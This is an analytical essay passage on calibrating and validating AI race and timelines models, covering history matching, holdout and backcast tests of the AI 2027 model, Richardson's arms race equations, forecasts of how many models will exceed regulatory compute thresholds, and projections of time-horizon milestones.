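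Positive values of $\lambda_x$ also account for 96 percent of the runs that reach the hundredfold gap. The policy advice depends on the sign of $\lambda_x$ too. Sytsma tests a package of technology and hardware controls that begins once the leader is five times as rich. At medium strength, the package prevents the hundredfold gap in 67 percent of the runs with a negative $\lambda_x$ but only 6 percent of those with a positive one.

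### Ranges for the feedback between technology and use

The ranges for $\beta$ and $\rho$ have a similar influence when $\lambda_x$ is negative. If hardware is plentiful, a lead grows when $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$, the tipping point from the first section. Suppose both gaps close at 0.15 a year, so the product has to exceed 0.0225. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum $M$, the share of draws that pass is

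$$1 - q + q\ln q, \qquad q = \frac{\lambda_x\lambda_z}{M^2}$$

as long as $q$ is no greater than 1.

| Maximum for $\beta$ and $\rho$ | Share of draws in which the lead grows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.15 | 0% |

No evidence favours one row over another. Most of the range from 0 to 1 lies above the tipping point, so the range is not neutral, even though it runs from no effect to a very strong one. The share also depends on the rate of catch-up. It falls from 89 to 49 percent when the maximum is back at 1 and the technology gap closes at Gan's 1.28 a year.

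Sytsma makes a reasonable case for wide ranges. A single value for a parameter nobody has observed would give false precision, and a narrow range might exclude a scenario that matters. Wide ranges let a modeller look for patterns that hold across many assumptions, such as the finding that early intervention works better than a stronger intervention later. Sytsma also says plainly that the results are not forecasts.

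That defence works for patterns but much less well for percentages. The share of runs that end in a self-reinforcing lead, 79 percent, would be a probability only if every value in each range were equally likely and the parameters were unrelated to each other, but readers will find it hard not to treat it as one. Sytsma's robustness checks don't address this, because they vary the hundredfold threshold, the economic parameters that have good evidence, and a few example scenarios by 20 percent, but not the ranges for $\beta$, $\rho$ or $\lambda_x$ that determine most of the outcomes.

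### Discarding draws that don't fit the past

A modeller can keep the wide ranges at first and then use records to narrow them. History matching, a method that petroleum engineers developed to fit models of oil fields to production records, does this by elimination. The modeller draws many sets of parameters, runs the model over a past period with each set, and discards those whose output is too far from what happened. The usual test is

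$$I(\Theta) = \frac{|m - \hat m(\Theta)|}{\sqrt{V_{\text{obs}} + V_{\text{model}}}}$$

As in the simulated method of moments, $m$ is the observed value and $\hat m(\Theta)$ the simulated one. $V_{\text{obs}}$ is the variance of the measurement error, and $V_{\text{model}}$ allows for error from the model's simplifications. Modellers commonly discard a draw when $I$ is above 3.

An invented example shows what the method could do for Sytsma's model. Suppose that hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps both start at 0.40, and both close at 0.15 a year without feedback. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\beta$ and $\rho$ share a single value $b$. After $t$ years, each gap is

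$$0.40\,e^{(b - 0.15)t}$$

so the lead grows if $b$ is above 0.15. Draws between 0 and 1 pass that mark 85 percent of the time.

Suppose the recorded gap is 0.36 after two years, and the two sources of error have a combined standard deviation of 0.05. The modeller keeps every draw that gives a gap between 0.21 and 0.51, which means every draw with $b$ below 0.27. This discards 73 percent of the draws, and the lead grows in 45 percent of the rest. If the gap is instead 0.30 after six years, with the same error, the modeller keeps only draws with $b$ below 0.17, and the lead grows in 12 percent of them. A longer record helps a lot because small differences in $b$ compound over time.

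History matching leaves a set of values that the record can't rule out, whereas a fit to a scenario target produces a single best value. In the two-year example, that set still allows both outcomes. If no draw survives, either the model is wrong or the allowance for error is too small. The allowance is partly a judgement, since nobody can measure $V_{\text{model}}$ directly, and a large enough value would rule out no draws.

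The measured lags between open and closed models are an obvious record for calibrating Gan's equation. A modeller could require each pair of $a_B$ and $\delta$ to reproduce the lag at several dates, together with the compute followers had at the time. Sytsma's model is harder to match to data because $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$ describe whole economies and no one publishes either as a time series. Adoption surveys and benchmark scores could serve as rough substitutes, with a larger allowance for error.

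History matching can rule out parameter values only for feedbacks that were already operating when the data were recorded. Learning from deployment may have been, but the strong self-improvement that positive values of $\lambda_x$ represent could hardly have been, because AI has only recently begun to take over research. A modeller who rejected every positive $\lambda_x$ because past leads had faded would be assuming that automated research changes nothing, which is one of the possibilities Sytsma built the model to examine.

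## Testing a calibrated model against the record

A good fit shows that a model can reproduce the data used to set its parameters. To test whether it can predict anything else, a modeller needs data that weren't used in the fit, or at least a check on how easily the fit could have come out differently.

The most closely argued case is the timelines model that the AI Futures Project published with its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. It forecast when a lab would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do as much as the lab's whole programming staff would if there were 30 copies of each person, all working 30 times as fast. The model covers only one lab, so it isn't a race model, but it supports the dates in a race scenario. A computational physicist reviewed its code that summer and published a long critique. The project has since revised the model and graded the scenario.

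### Holding back part of the record

In a holdout test, the modeller fits the model to data from before a cut-off date and compares its predictions with what happened afterwards. For example, a line fitted to METR's time horizons in early 2024, when they were doubling about every seven months, would have predicted 11-fold growth over the next two years. At the four-month doubling time that followed, horizons grew 64-fold, so the prediction was too low by a factor of almost six. When a model underestimates the growth rate like this, its errors all fall on one side and grow with distance from the cut-off, while errors scattered on both sides suggest noise.

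Old published forecasts are the strictest holdout tests because the forecasters couldn't have seen the later data. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast advanced AI using estimates of the human brain's computation, and Tom Davidson later extended the approach. A retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted by a reader in the comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found both forecasts close on spending and hardware prices but too low on algorithmic progress, which they put at 30 percent a year when it was about 200 percent. Over five years, the forecast rate gives 3.7-fold growth, while the actual rate gives about 243-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition whose easy performance target made algorithms look unimportant.

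Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040. With updated inputs, it gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post introducing the AI Futures Project's revised model. A holdout test should therefore evaluate a model's parts as well as its final answer.

The project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It compared each quantitative prediction for 2025 with what happened and expressed the result as a pace, where 1x means exactly as fast as the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted.

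That figure depends on how the graders averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule. The individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The AI Futures Project considers compute less informative than capability, so it averaged by category instead, which gives 58 to 66 percent. This seems reasonable, but a grader who picks the weights after seeing the results can move the figure by 20 points.

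Reviewers can also grade the same prediction differently. The scenario predicted that coding agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025, up from 72 percent. The project's graders found a best score of 74.5 percent, from Claude Opus 4.1, and called progress surprisingly slow. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, listed the same model at 80 percent and a September model at 82 percent, and called the prediction "remarkably close". The two reviews probably used scores from different test set-ups. Forecasters can prevent such disputes by naming the exact test, scoring rule and date in advance.

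The time horizon grade depends on which curve the data is compared with, because the forecasters mistakenly published one that didn't represent their model well. METR's 80 percent horizon grew at 1.04x the pace of a typical simulation that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66x the pace of the published curve. That curve was a sketch meant to give a rough sense of the model, not output from it, so comparing new data with the curve didn't test the model. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later agreed that the curve wasn't representative.

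Predicting benchmark scores accurately also doesn't validate a model's predicted date for human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Testing a model on held-out scores can't settle whether they are right about benchmarks.

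A modeller can also test a model by running it backwards. The AI 2027 model assumed that AI was making research about 1.1 times as fast in 2025, and that this factor would climb steadily until the superhuman coder arrived. When a critic extended the same formula back to 2022, the factor fell to about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing research down. It would also mean that research was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools had added only 3 to 30 percent. The forecasters had set the formula to match 2025, so checking it against that year would not have revealed the problem.

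### Beating a plain trend line

A complicated model should predict better than a ruler. To check, a modeller fits both to the same early data and compares their errors on the later data:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{trend}}}$$

Here $E$ is the average squared error on a logarithmic scale. If the trend line misses by a factor of 2 and the model by a factor of 1.5, the skill is 0.66. A model with a skill of zero or less has failed, because its extra parameters have not made it more accurate than the trend line.

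The original AI 2027 model fit METR's past data poorly. When a critic added the model's research speed-ups to its central curves, the faster curve did not fit the data at all and the slower one fit only loosely. METR had used a simple exponential, which the critic thought sensible with only 11 data points.

Trend lines assume that the causes of progress will keep growing as before, a weakness this test can't detect. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objects to simple extrapolation because chips, money and staff can't keep growing at recent rates, while automation could speed progress up. A model that only matches the trend line's accuracy on this test might still be more useful when those inputs change. But the case for it then depends on how sound its causal assumptions are, and its fit to the record adds no support.

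The predicted date also depends on the choice of trend line. With project lead Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the revised model predicts that all coding will be automated in 2029. If horizons grow exponentially instead of faster than exponentially, the date moves to 2034. If the exponential uses the recent four-month doubling time, the date is 2030.

### Changing the shape of the curve

The next test is to refit the data with other plausible equations. If the equations fit about equally well but predict very different futures, the data don't support any one of the predictions.

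One version of the AI 2027 model made each doubling of the time horizon take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the initial doubling takes $T_0$ and each doubling is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

This never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$, however large $n$ gets. With the model's central values of $T_0 = 4.5$ months and $\alpha = 0.1$, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long it takes to reach 250 hours, or about a month and a half of work, excluding any speed-up from AI research.

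| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 46 | 17 years | 45 months |

The second curve fails a basic sanity check because it barely depends on how good AI is today. Cutting the starting capability by a factor of 60 billion delays it by only about 15 months.

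The critic then fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data, one with shrinking doubling times and the other an exponential with a slight upward bend. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the first reached an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

The project's second method had a similar problem with a ceiling. It fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, to predict when AI would reach 1.5, the estimated score of the best human. The forecasters assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and reported that varying it from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference, but all of those values are above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5, and when the critic fitted the ceiling to the data, the curve had already almost levelled off. The simulation didn't use this curve directly, though, because the forecasters entered their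 own estimates of the date.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the original model gave 45 percent weight to exponential growth, 45 percent to faster growth and 10 percent to slower growth. He had set the 10 percent shrinkage in doubling times by hand because it seemed roughly reasonable. He now gives faster growth about 90 percent and allows a wide range for its strength. His main argument is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. He also thinks going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five.

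Lifland acknowledges that his belief in eventual faster growth hardly depends on past data, which makes it nearly impossible to test by refitting old horizons. But if his argument is right, AI's success rate should fall less steeply with task length as AI gets better at sustained work, and METR could check for this. Lifland told AXRP that it doesn't seem to be happening yet.

The revision shows how much the equations mattered. With central values for the parameters, the original model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicts December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five-year delay roughly as follows:

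| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| Adding experimental compute as a research input | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the delay came from horizons growing more slowly than predicted. Much of the largest component of the delay came from a conceptual mistake in the original model, which assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, progress would stay twice as fast forever, even though improvements get harder to find. The forecasters were unlikely to catch this mistake by comparing the model's output with past horizons, because AI had done so little of the research that produced those horizons.

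In reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several errors and paid the critic a $500 bounty. They maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility and challenged others to build a better model. The critic argued that a model with neither a strong theoretical basis nor a tested fit shouldn't guide anyone's decisions, even if no better one exists. Despite most of these objections, a forecast can still be used to show that an early date is possible, but not to decide how many years a government has left to act.

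### Removing one observation at a time

A modeller can also refit the model once for each observation, leaving out a different one each time. The model fails this test if leaving out a single observation changes the conclusion. Sharma's estimate of compute growth is a mild case of such sensitivity, because one low outlier pulls it down.

The newest observation needs the most care. In a line fitted to 11 evenly spaced points, changing the last value moves the line at that date about three and a half times as far as changing the middle value by the same amount moves it at the middle date. The newest AI system's horizon is also usually the hardest to measure.

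Selectively leaving out data points can hide a poor fit. The AI 2027 graph omitted GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the forecasters said these models' time horizons were too short to be meaningful. GPT-3's horizon was two seconds, but the graph included GPT-3.5, whose horizon was only eight seconds. The curve fits worse when the older models are included. A rule for exclusions is much more convincing if the modeller writes it down before drawing the graph.

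### Recovering known answers

The last test uses simulated data. The modeller picks true values for the parameters, simulates a record as short and noisy as the real one, fits the model to it, and repeats this many times. The estimates should cluster around the true values. If they scatter widely or cluster around other values, the real data can't identify those parameters either.

Suppose that horizons grow exponentially, and METR measures 12 evenly spaced models over six years with a typical error of a factor of two. A modeller who allows for a bend fits

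$$\log_2 h = c + bt + qt^2$$

where $h$ is the horizon, $t$ is time in years and $q$ is the bend. The true $q$ is zero, but the estimates will scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 0.09. An estimate of 0.1 would therefore be unremarkable. Projected five years ahead, it would add 2.5 doublings, making the horizon almost six times as long as it would be without the bend.

Ho, Denain and colleagues used this kind of test to find the false alarms in their search for a recent acceleration. Race modellers could apply it to strategic parameters. In Gan's model, for instance, it would show that the research share alone isn't enough to distinguish the size of the prize from the reward for speed.

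### Thirty-three parameters or eight

A model with more parameters can match past data more easily, but then it is harder to tell why it matches. In the METR note that cuts the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight, Kwa warns that complex models can be more accurate but are also prone to overfitting, which means matching chance patterns in the data that won't recur.

| | AI Futures Model | METR's simpler model |
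|---|---|---|
| Measure of capability | Time horizon | None; algorithmic efficiency enters directly |
| Growth of time horizons | Can be faster than exponential | Not modelled |
| Automation | Reaches all coding | Approaches all research but never gets there |
| Research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | Separate, with about six parameters | Left out |
| Compute and labour | Mild complements | Cobb-Douglas |
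| Main output | Dates from automated coding to superintelligence | Date of 99 percent automation of AI research |

Kwa dropped the time horizon because he considers it too poorly defined to show whether its doublings are speeding up. The larger model's dates depend heavily on whether they are. He would prefer to estimate automation from direct evidence, such as how much faster people work with AI.

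The simpler model is easier to examine. Its forecasts depend mostly on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much more efficient AI must become to automate more tasks. Both parameters must be near the pessimistic end of their ranges for 99 percent automation to arrive after 2036. Labour's share of research has surprisingly little effect, because automation and chip purchases are both growing fast.

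Kwa's median is 2032. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Model puts automated coding in late 2030, and Lifland's own estimate is mid-2032 after allowing for mistakes and shortages of data. These dates are close partly by coincidence, because they refer to different milestones. The two models also share much of their structure, and Kwa took his parameter values from other timelines models and from asking around. He chose his compute projection after 2030 to approximate the one in the larger AI Futures Model. The models' agreement shows that many of the details Kwa's model drops don't affect the date much, but it isn't independent evidence that the date is right.

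Neither model has passed a holdout test on automation, which had barely begun before 2025. The AI Futures Model simulates the years since the early 2010s, but Lifland uses that history to set how quickly improvements get harder to find, so the same history can't test that value. A modeller could instead set it using data up to 2022, say, and check it against data from 2023 to 2025, although this would still mostly test how well the model fits research done by humans.

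Detail helped the AI Futures Project trace its five-year revision to particular causes, because its model had separate parts for them, whereas someone who revises a gut feeling can't say which belief was wrong. Detail also lets researchers study questions that Kwa's model can't address, such as what happens if AI becomes much better at choosing experiments. Kwa calls the detail admirable and, to some extent, necessary. A sensible compromise is to use a small model to find out which parameters control the predicted date, and add detail only where it changes the answer or where someone could measure it.

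### A wargame that ran ahead of its designers

*Intelligence Rising* is a wargame in which teams play governments and technology companies racing to develop AI. In 2019 its designers made AI advance faster than their median forecasts, partly to surprise players and partly so that world politics would still look familiar by the end of the game. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that the faster pace proved "surprisingly more accurate".

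This is weak evidence, because the designers assessed their own game and published no numerical comparison. It is still a useful warning about calibrating to expert judgement, because a modeller in 2019 would normally have used the designers' medians, which were too slow. Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was also too slow, while AI 2027's forecast was too fast.

Real companies might also behave differently from the teams in the game, even if its technology advanced at the right speed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In almost all of them, the facilitator offered the team with the most advanced AI a chance to delay deployment over safety concerns, and no team took it. Defections from the few agreements to slow down were common. These results come from players who were mostly interested in AI risk and from facilitators who decided the outcomes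 of many actions.

### Richardson's arms race

An older model shows how far apart the two kinds of success can be. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, described an arms race with two equations. If $x$ and $y$ are the yearly military budgets of two blocs,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = kx - ay + h$$

Here $k$ is how strongly each bloc responds to the other's spending, $a$ is the restraint that comes from the cost of its own, and $g$ and $h$ are standing grievances. Adding the equations gives

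$$\frac{d(x+y)}{dt} = (k-a)(x+y) + (g+h)$$

so the yearly increase in total spending should lie on a straight line when plotted against the total.

Richardson tried this on France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. Their combined budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the four yearly increases lie almost perfectly on a line with a slope of 0.73 ($R^2 = 0.999$). The line also does well on the tests above. The slope stays between 0.72 and 0.75 when any one increase is left out. A line fitted to the first three increases predicts £51 million for the last one, and the actual increase was £50 million.

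But the slope is only the difference between $k$ and $a$. With $k = 0.93$ and $a = 0.20$, the blocs react strongly to each other. With $k = 0$ and $a = -0.73$, they ignore each other, and each bloc's spending feeds its own growth, perhaps through the influence of arms manufacturers. Both versions give the same total every year. If one bloc had frozen its budget, the other's spending would have grown more slowly in the first version and as before in the second.

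The gap between the blocs contains the missing information. Subtracting the equations gives

$$\frac{d(x-y)}{dt} = -(k+a)(x-y) + (g-h)$$

In the model, the gap settles towards a fixed level if the blocs react to each other and tends to keep widening if they don't. The actual gap grew from £31 million in 1909 to £51 million in 1912, then shrank to £44 million in 1913. Five budgets are too few to decide between the two versions of the model.

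When economists later estimated such equations for other rivalries, the coefficients often changed with the period and the exact specification. India and Pakistan are the usual example of a fairly steady reaction, while studies of Greece and Turkey disagree about whether the two countries react to each other at all. A modeller who assumes that AI labs react to each other with constant strength is using an assumption that has had mixed success even with decades of data on military budgets.

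### Observations that would test the strategy

Total AI progress has the same limitation as Richardson's total spending. Labs that watch each other closely and labs that each follow their own plan could produce identical growth in compute and capability. To test the strategic part of a race model, a modeller has to see what one lab does when something happens to another:

$$z_{i,t} = u_i + v_t + \phi\,e_{i,t} + \text{error}$$

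Here $z_{i,t}$ is something lab $i$ chooses in month $t$, such as its research spending. The term $u_i$ is the lab's usual level of $z$, $v_t$ captures changes that affect every lab, such as cheaper chips, and $e_{i,t}$ measures how exposed the lab is to an event at a rival. The size of the lab's reaction to that exposure is $\phi$. Exposure has to differ between labs, because if they were all equally exposed, $v_t$ would absorb the reaction.

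The most common event is a rival's release. A new coding model, for example, is a bigger threat to a lab that earns most of its money from programmers than to one that sells mainly to consumers. If the first lab raises its research spending or brings forward its own release, that suggests racing. If its models improve without any change in spending or timing, it may simply have learned from the rival's model. A modeller who looks only at capability can't distinguish racing from learning from a rival.

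AI 2027 had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, while the AI Futures Project's grading of the scenario now puts the lead among top American companies at zero to two months. This counts against the scenario's market structure, but it doesn't show why the race is close. Labs could be responding to each other, copying each other or buying similar chips at similar times.

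A pause by one lab would be more informative, because models differ in what they predict would follow. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down or speed up depends on the size of the prize, so their response would help the modeller estimate that size, which had to be assumed in the original calibration. The modeller should look at rivals' spending and planned release dates rather than their capabilities, which will keep rising for a while because of work already done. It would also help to know why the lab paused. If it had discovered a danger that its rivals share, they might slow down out of caution, and the modeller could mistake this for a response to weaker competition.

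The cleanest evidence would probably come from a lab losing chips for reasons unrelated to its research, such as a fire at a data centre or a sudden export restriction. Almost any model would predict that the affected lab slows down, so the useful test is whether the model correctly predicts how rivals respond. They might relax because the threat has receded, or spend more because the race is now easier to win. The modeller should predict which response will occur, and its approximate size, before looking at the data. If a small change to an unmeasured parameter can produce either response, the event is useful only for calibrating the model.

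## Projecting a calibrated model to future thresholds

After testing a race model against historical data, a modeller can run it forward to thresholds that nobody has crossed. The effect of a parameter error depends on the threshold. For a legal compute limit, the error changes the projected number of AI models the law covers, and for a capability milestone, it changes the projected date. At a tipping point, it can change the projection from a lead that fades to one that keeps growing.

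### How many models will exceed a legal limit

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed two limits on training compute by the end of 2028. One is the EU AI Act's $10^{25}$ FLOP. The other is $10^{26}$ FLOP, from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, a rule on exports of chips and models. The data are 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. The forecast works as follows:

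1. Project the total compute used for AI. Past training runs suggest growth of 6.3x a year and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* suggests 3.4x. Kumar and Manning give the lower figure three times the weight, which makes 4.1x.
2. Assign 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.
3. Draw the largest model's share of that training compute from a range of 5 to 50 percent.
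4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.
5. Draw models of each size until the compute for that size runs out, then count those above each limit.

Repeating this 1,000 times gives the medians and 90 percent intervals below.

| End of year | Models above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Models above $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
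| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI later listed 33 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP through mid-2025. This is close to the forecast, whose median rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025. Only two models on the list have estimates above $10^{26}$ FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

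The count is uncertain. Epoch AI found 22 more models that might exceed the lower limit, and eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate. Its estimates of compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Six of the estimates fall between 1.0 and 1.2 times the limit. One of these is for Inflection-2.5, whose developer reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the limit. Epoch AI includes the model anyway because it outperforms a predecessor that used $10^{25}$ FLOP.

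Kumar and Manning also ran their method on 2020 to 2023 and found that the 90 percent intervals contained every observed count. The rules for dividing compute came from the same years, so this isn't a holdout test, although they call it considerable evidence for the forecast. The end of 2024 provides a slightly better test. The method gave 23 models and Epoch AI had counted 24, although Kumar and Manning had already fixed the largest model at its actual size. The figures for 2026 are hard to check because labs publish little about recent training runs.

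Projected model counts depend heavily on the forecasting method. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run, the number of notable models each year and how many of them come close to the largest. Its median forecast is about 30 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP at the start of 2027 and 80 at the start of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24 and 47. By 2030, its conservative, median and aggressive scenarios give 61, 235 and 528 such models.

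*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, forecasts the number of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Its intervals run from 25 models to 2,007, which is too wide to help a regulator decide how many staff to hire.

### Why a fixed limit catches more models every year

In Kumar and Manning's data, models ten times as large receive about ten times as much compute in total. Each tenfold band of model size therefore contains roughly the same number of models. If developers release $n$ models a year in each band, the largest model uses $F$ FLOP and the legal limit is $L$, then

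$$\text{new models above the limit each year} \approx n \log_{10}\frac{F}{L}$$

When $F$ grows by a factor of $g$ a year, the number of new models above a fixed threshold rises by $n \log_{10} g$ each year. With 15 models per band and growth of 4.1x, it rises by about nine. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 22, 32, 40 and 48 new models above $10^{25}$ FLOP from 2025 to 2028, an increase of eight to ten each year. The total therefore grows roughly with the square of time, faster than linearly but slower than exponentially.

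Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU limit to $10^{26}$ FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median projections are 45 models above the current limit at the end of 2025 and 47 above the higher one at the end of 2027, so raising the limit would delay reaching about the same number of models by two years.

A limit that moves with the frontier would cover a steadier number of models. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest model to date. But a leading lab could then remove rivals' models from the rules by announcing a training run ten times as large as any before it. Erben and colleagues warn that labs might therefore disclose their largest runs strategically, and suggest that the regulator review the limit twice a year instead. As of April 2026, the European Commission had not committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments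 had asked for one (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

### When compute stops tracking capability

If algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given capability by 3x a year, a capability that took $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2023 takes $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ in 2026. At 10x a year, it takes $10^{22}$. A regulator who wants to cover every model above a certain capability should therefore lower the compute threshold over time, while one who can assess only a few models should raise it. Erben and colleagues prefer to set the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which doesn't require knowing the rate of algorithmic progress.

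Labs can also improve a model by using more compute after the main training run or each time the model answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only $10^{24}$ if the model reasons at length or generates many answers. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The two legal thresholds that the paper compares, the EU's and one from a revoked US executive order, do not count the compute used to run a model.

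GPT-5 shows that this affects projections. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at about $10^{27}$ FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. A modeller who expected GPT-5's capabilities to arrive with the first $10^{27}$ FLOP run would have dated them too late, because the largest run that Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4's, used about half that much.

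### Dating a capability milestone

The simplest way to date a milestone is to count the doublings left and multiply by the time each one takes. If the time horizon is now $H_0$, the milestone is $H^*$ and the doubling time is $D$, the wait is

$$T = D \log_2 \frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

Suppose the milestone is a 50 percent horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and the horizon is now 16 hours. The horizon must grow 125-fold, or about seven doublings. METR (2026) published doubling-time estimates with its updated task suite in January: 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole record since 2019. Seven doublings take 1.7 years at 89 days each, 2.3 years at four months and 3.7 years at 196 days.

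The starting point is also uncertain. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. No newer figure resolves this uncertainty, and METR appears not to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

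| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | 89 days each | 4 months each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 7.9 | 23 months | 32 months | 51 months |
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 45 months |
| 55 hours | 5.2 | 15 months | 21 months | 33 months |

These waits start from March 2026, when METR tested the model, so the dates in the table range from mid-2027 to the first half of 2030.

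Forecasters choose the finish line by judgement. If a forecaster lowers the horizon needed to automate a job from three working years to one, that removes $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the milestone arrives about six months earlier, although nothing about AI has changed. Changing the required reliability has a similar effect. If the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent adds two doublings, or eight months.

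A twofold error in the starting or required horizon moves the projected date by only one doubling time. A one-month error in the doubling time moves it by seven months if the projection spans seven doublings, because the error applies to each one.

METR's choice of tasks also affects the doubling time. When METR changed its task suite, the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. This added between 1.3 and 1.9 doublings to the measured progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR notes that the new doubling time is within the confidence interval of the old one.

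The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent pace of about 10x a year will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow faster than the total. If horizons double every four months for one more year and every seven months after that, the 2,000-hour milestone arrives after 3.3 years instead of 2.3. Slower compute growth could delay the milestone further, as Whitfill and colleagues found, while automated research could bring it forward.

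The gap between two rivals is easier to predict than the date when either reaches a milestone. Suppose a follower's horizon is half the leader's and both have the same doubling time. The follower then reaches any milestone one doubling time after the leader, or 89 to 196 days later. This gap doesn't depend on the horizon the milestone requires, or on any measurement error that affects both labs in the same proportion. A race model may therefore give a useful estimate of the leader's margin even if its predicted dates are years off. But this requires both labs to keep the same pace, which they won't if being ahead speeds up the leader's progress.

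### Where a small error changes the outcome

Errors matter much more near a tipping point. In the earlier case of a lab where AI does all the research and only labour matters, algorithmic progress speeds up if $\varphi = \lambda - \beta$ is positive and slows down if it is negative. Starting from a growth rate $g_0$, the rate after $t$ years is

$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 - \varphi g_0 t}$$

The table starts from growth of 3x a year, so $g_0 = \ln 3$.

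| $\varphi$ | Growth after 2 years | Growth after 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 2.7x a year | 2.0x a year | Keeps slowing |
| 0 | 3.0x a year | 3.0x a year | Steady |
| 0.05 | 3.4x a year | 11x a year | Infinite after 18 years |

Real growth can't become infinite, so some limit outside the equation would have to stop it. But the top and bottom rows still describe very different futures, even though their rates after two years are close, at 2.7x and 3.4x a year. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast gave a much wider range for algorithmic progress, from 1.8x to 5.3x a year, so a modeller with only two years of data couldn't tell which row the world was following.

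More data helps less here than it does with dates. Suppose a modeller estimates the returns to research at 1.2, where anything above 1 means acceleration, with a standard error of 0.4 (an invented figure). If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that the true value is above 1 is about 69 percent. Halving the standard error typically takes four times as much data and raises the probability only to 84 percent. If the true value is 1.02, even a very good dataset may not show whether it is above 1.

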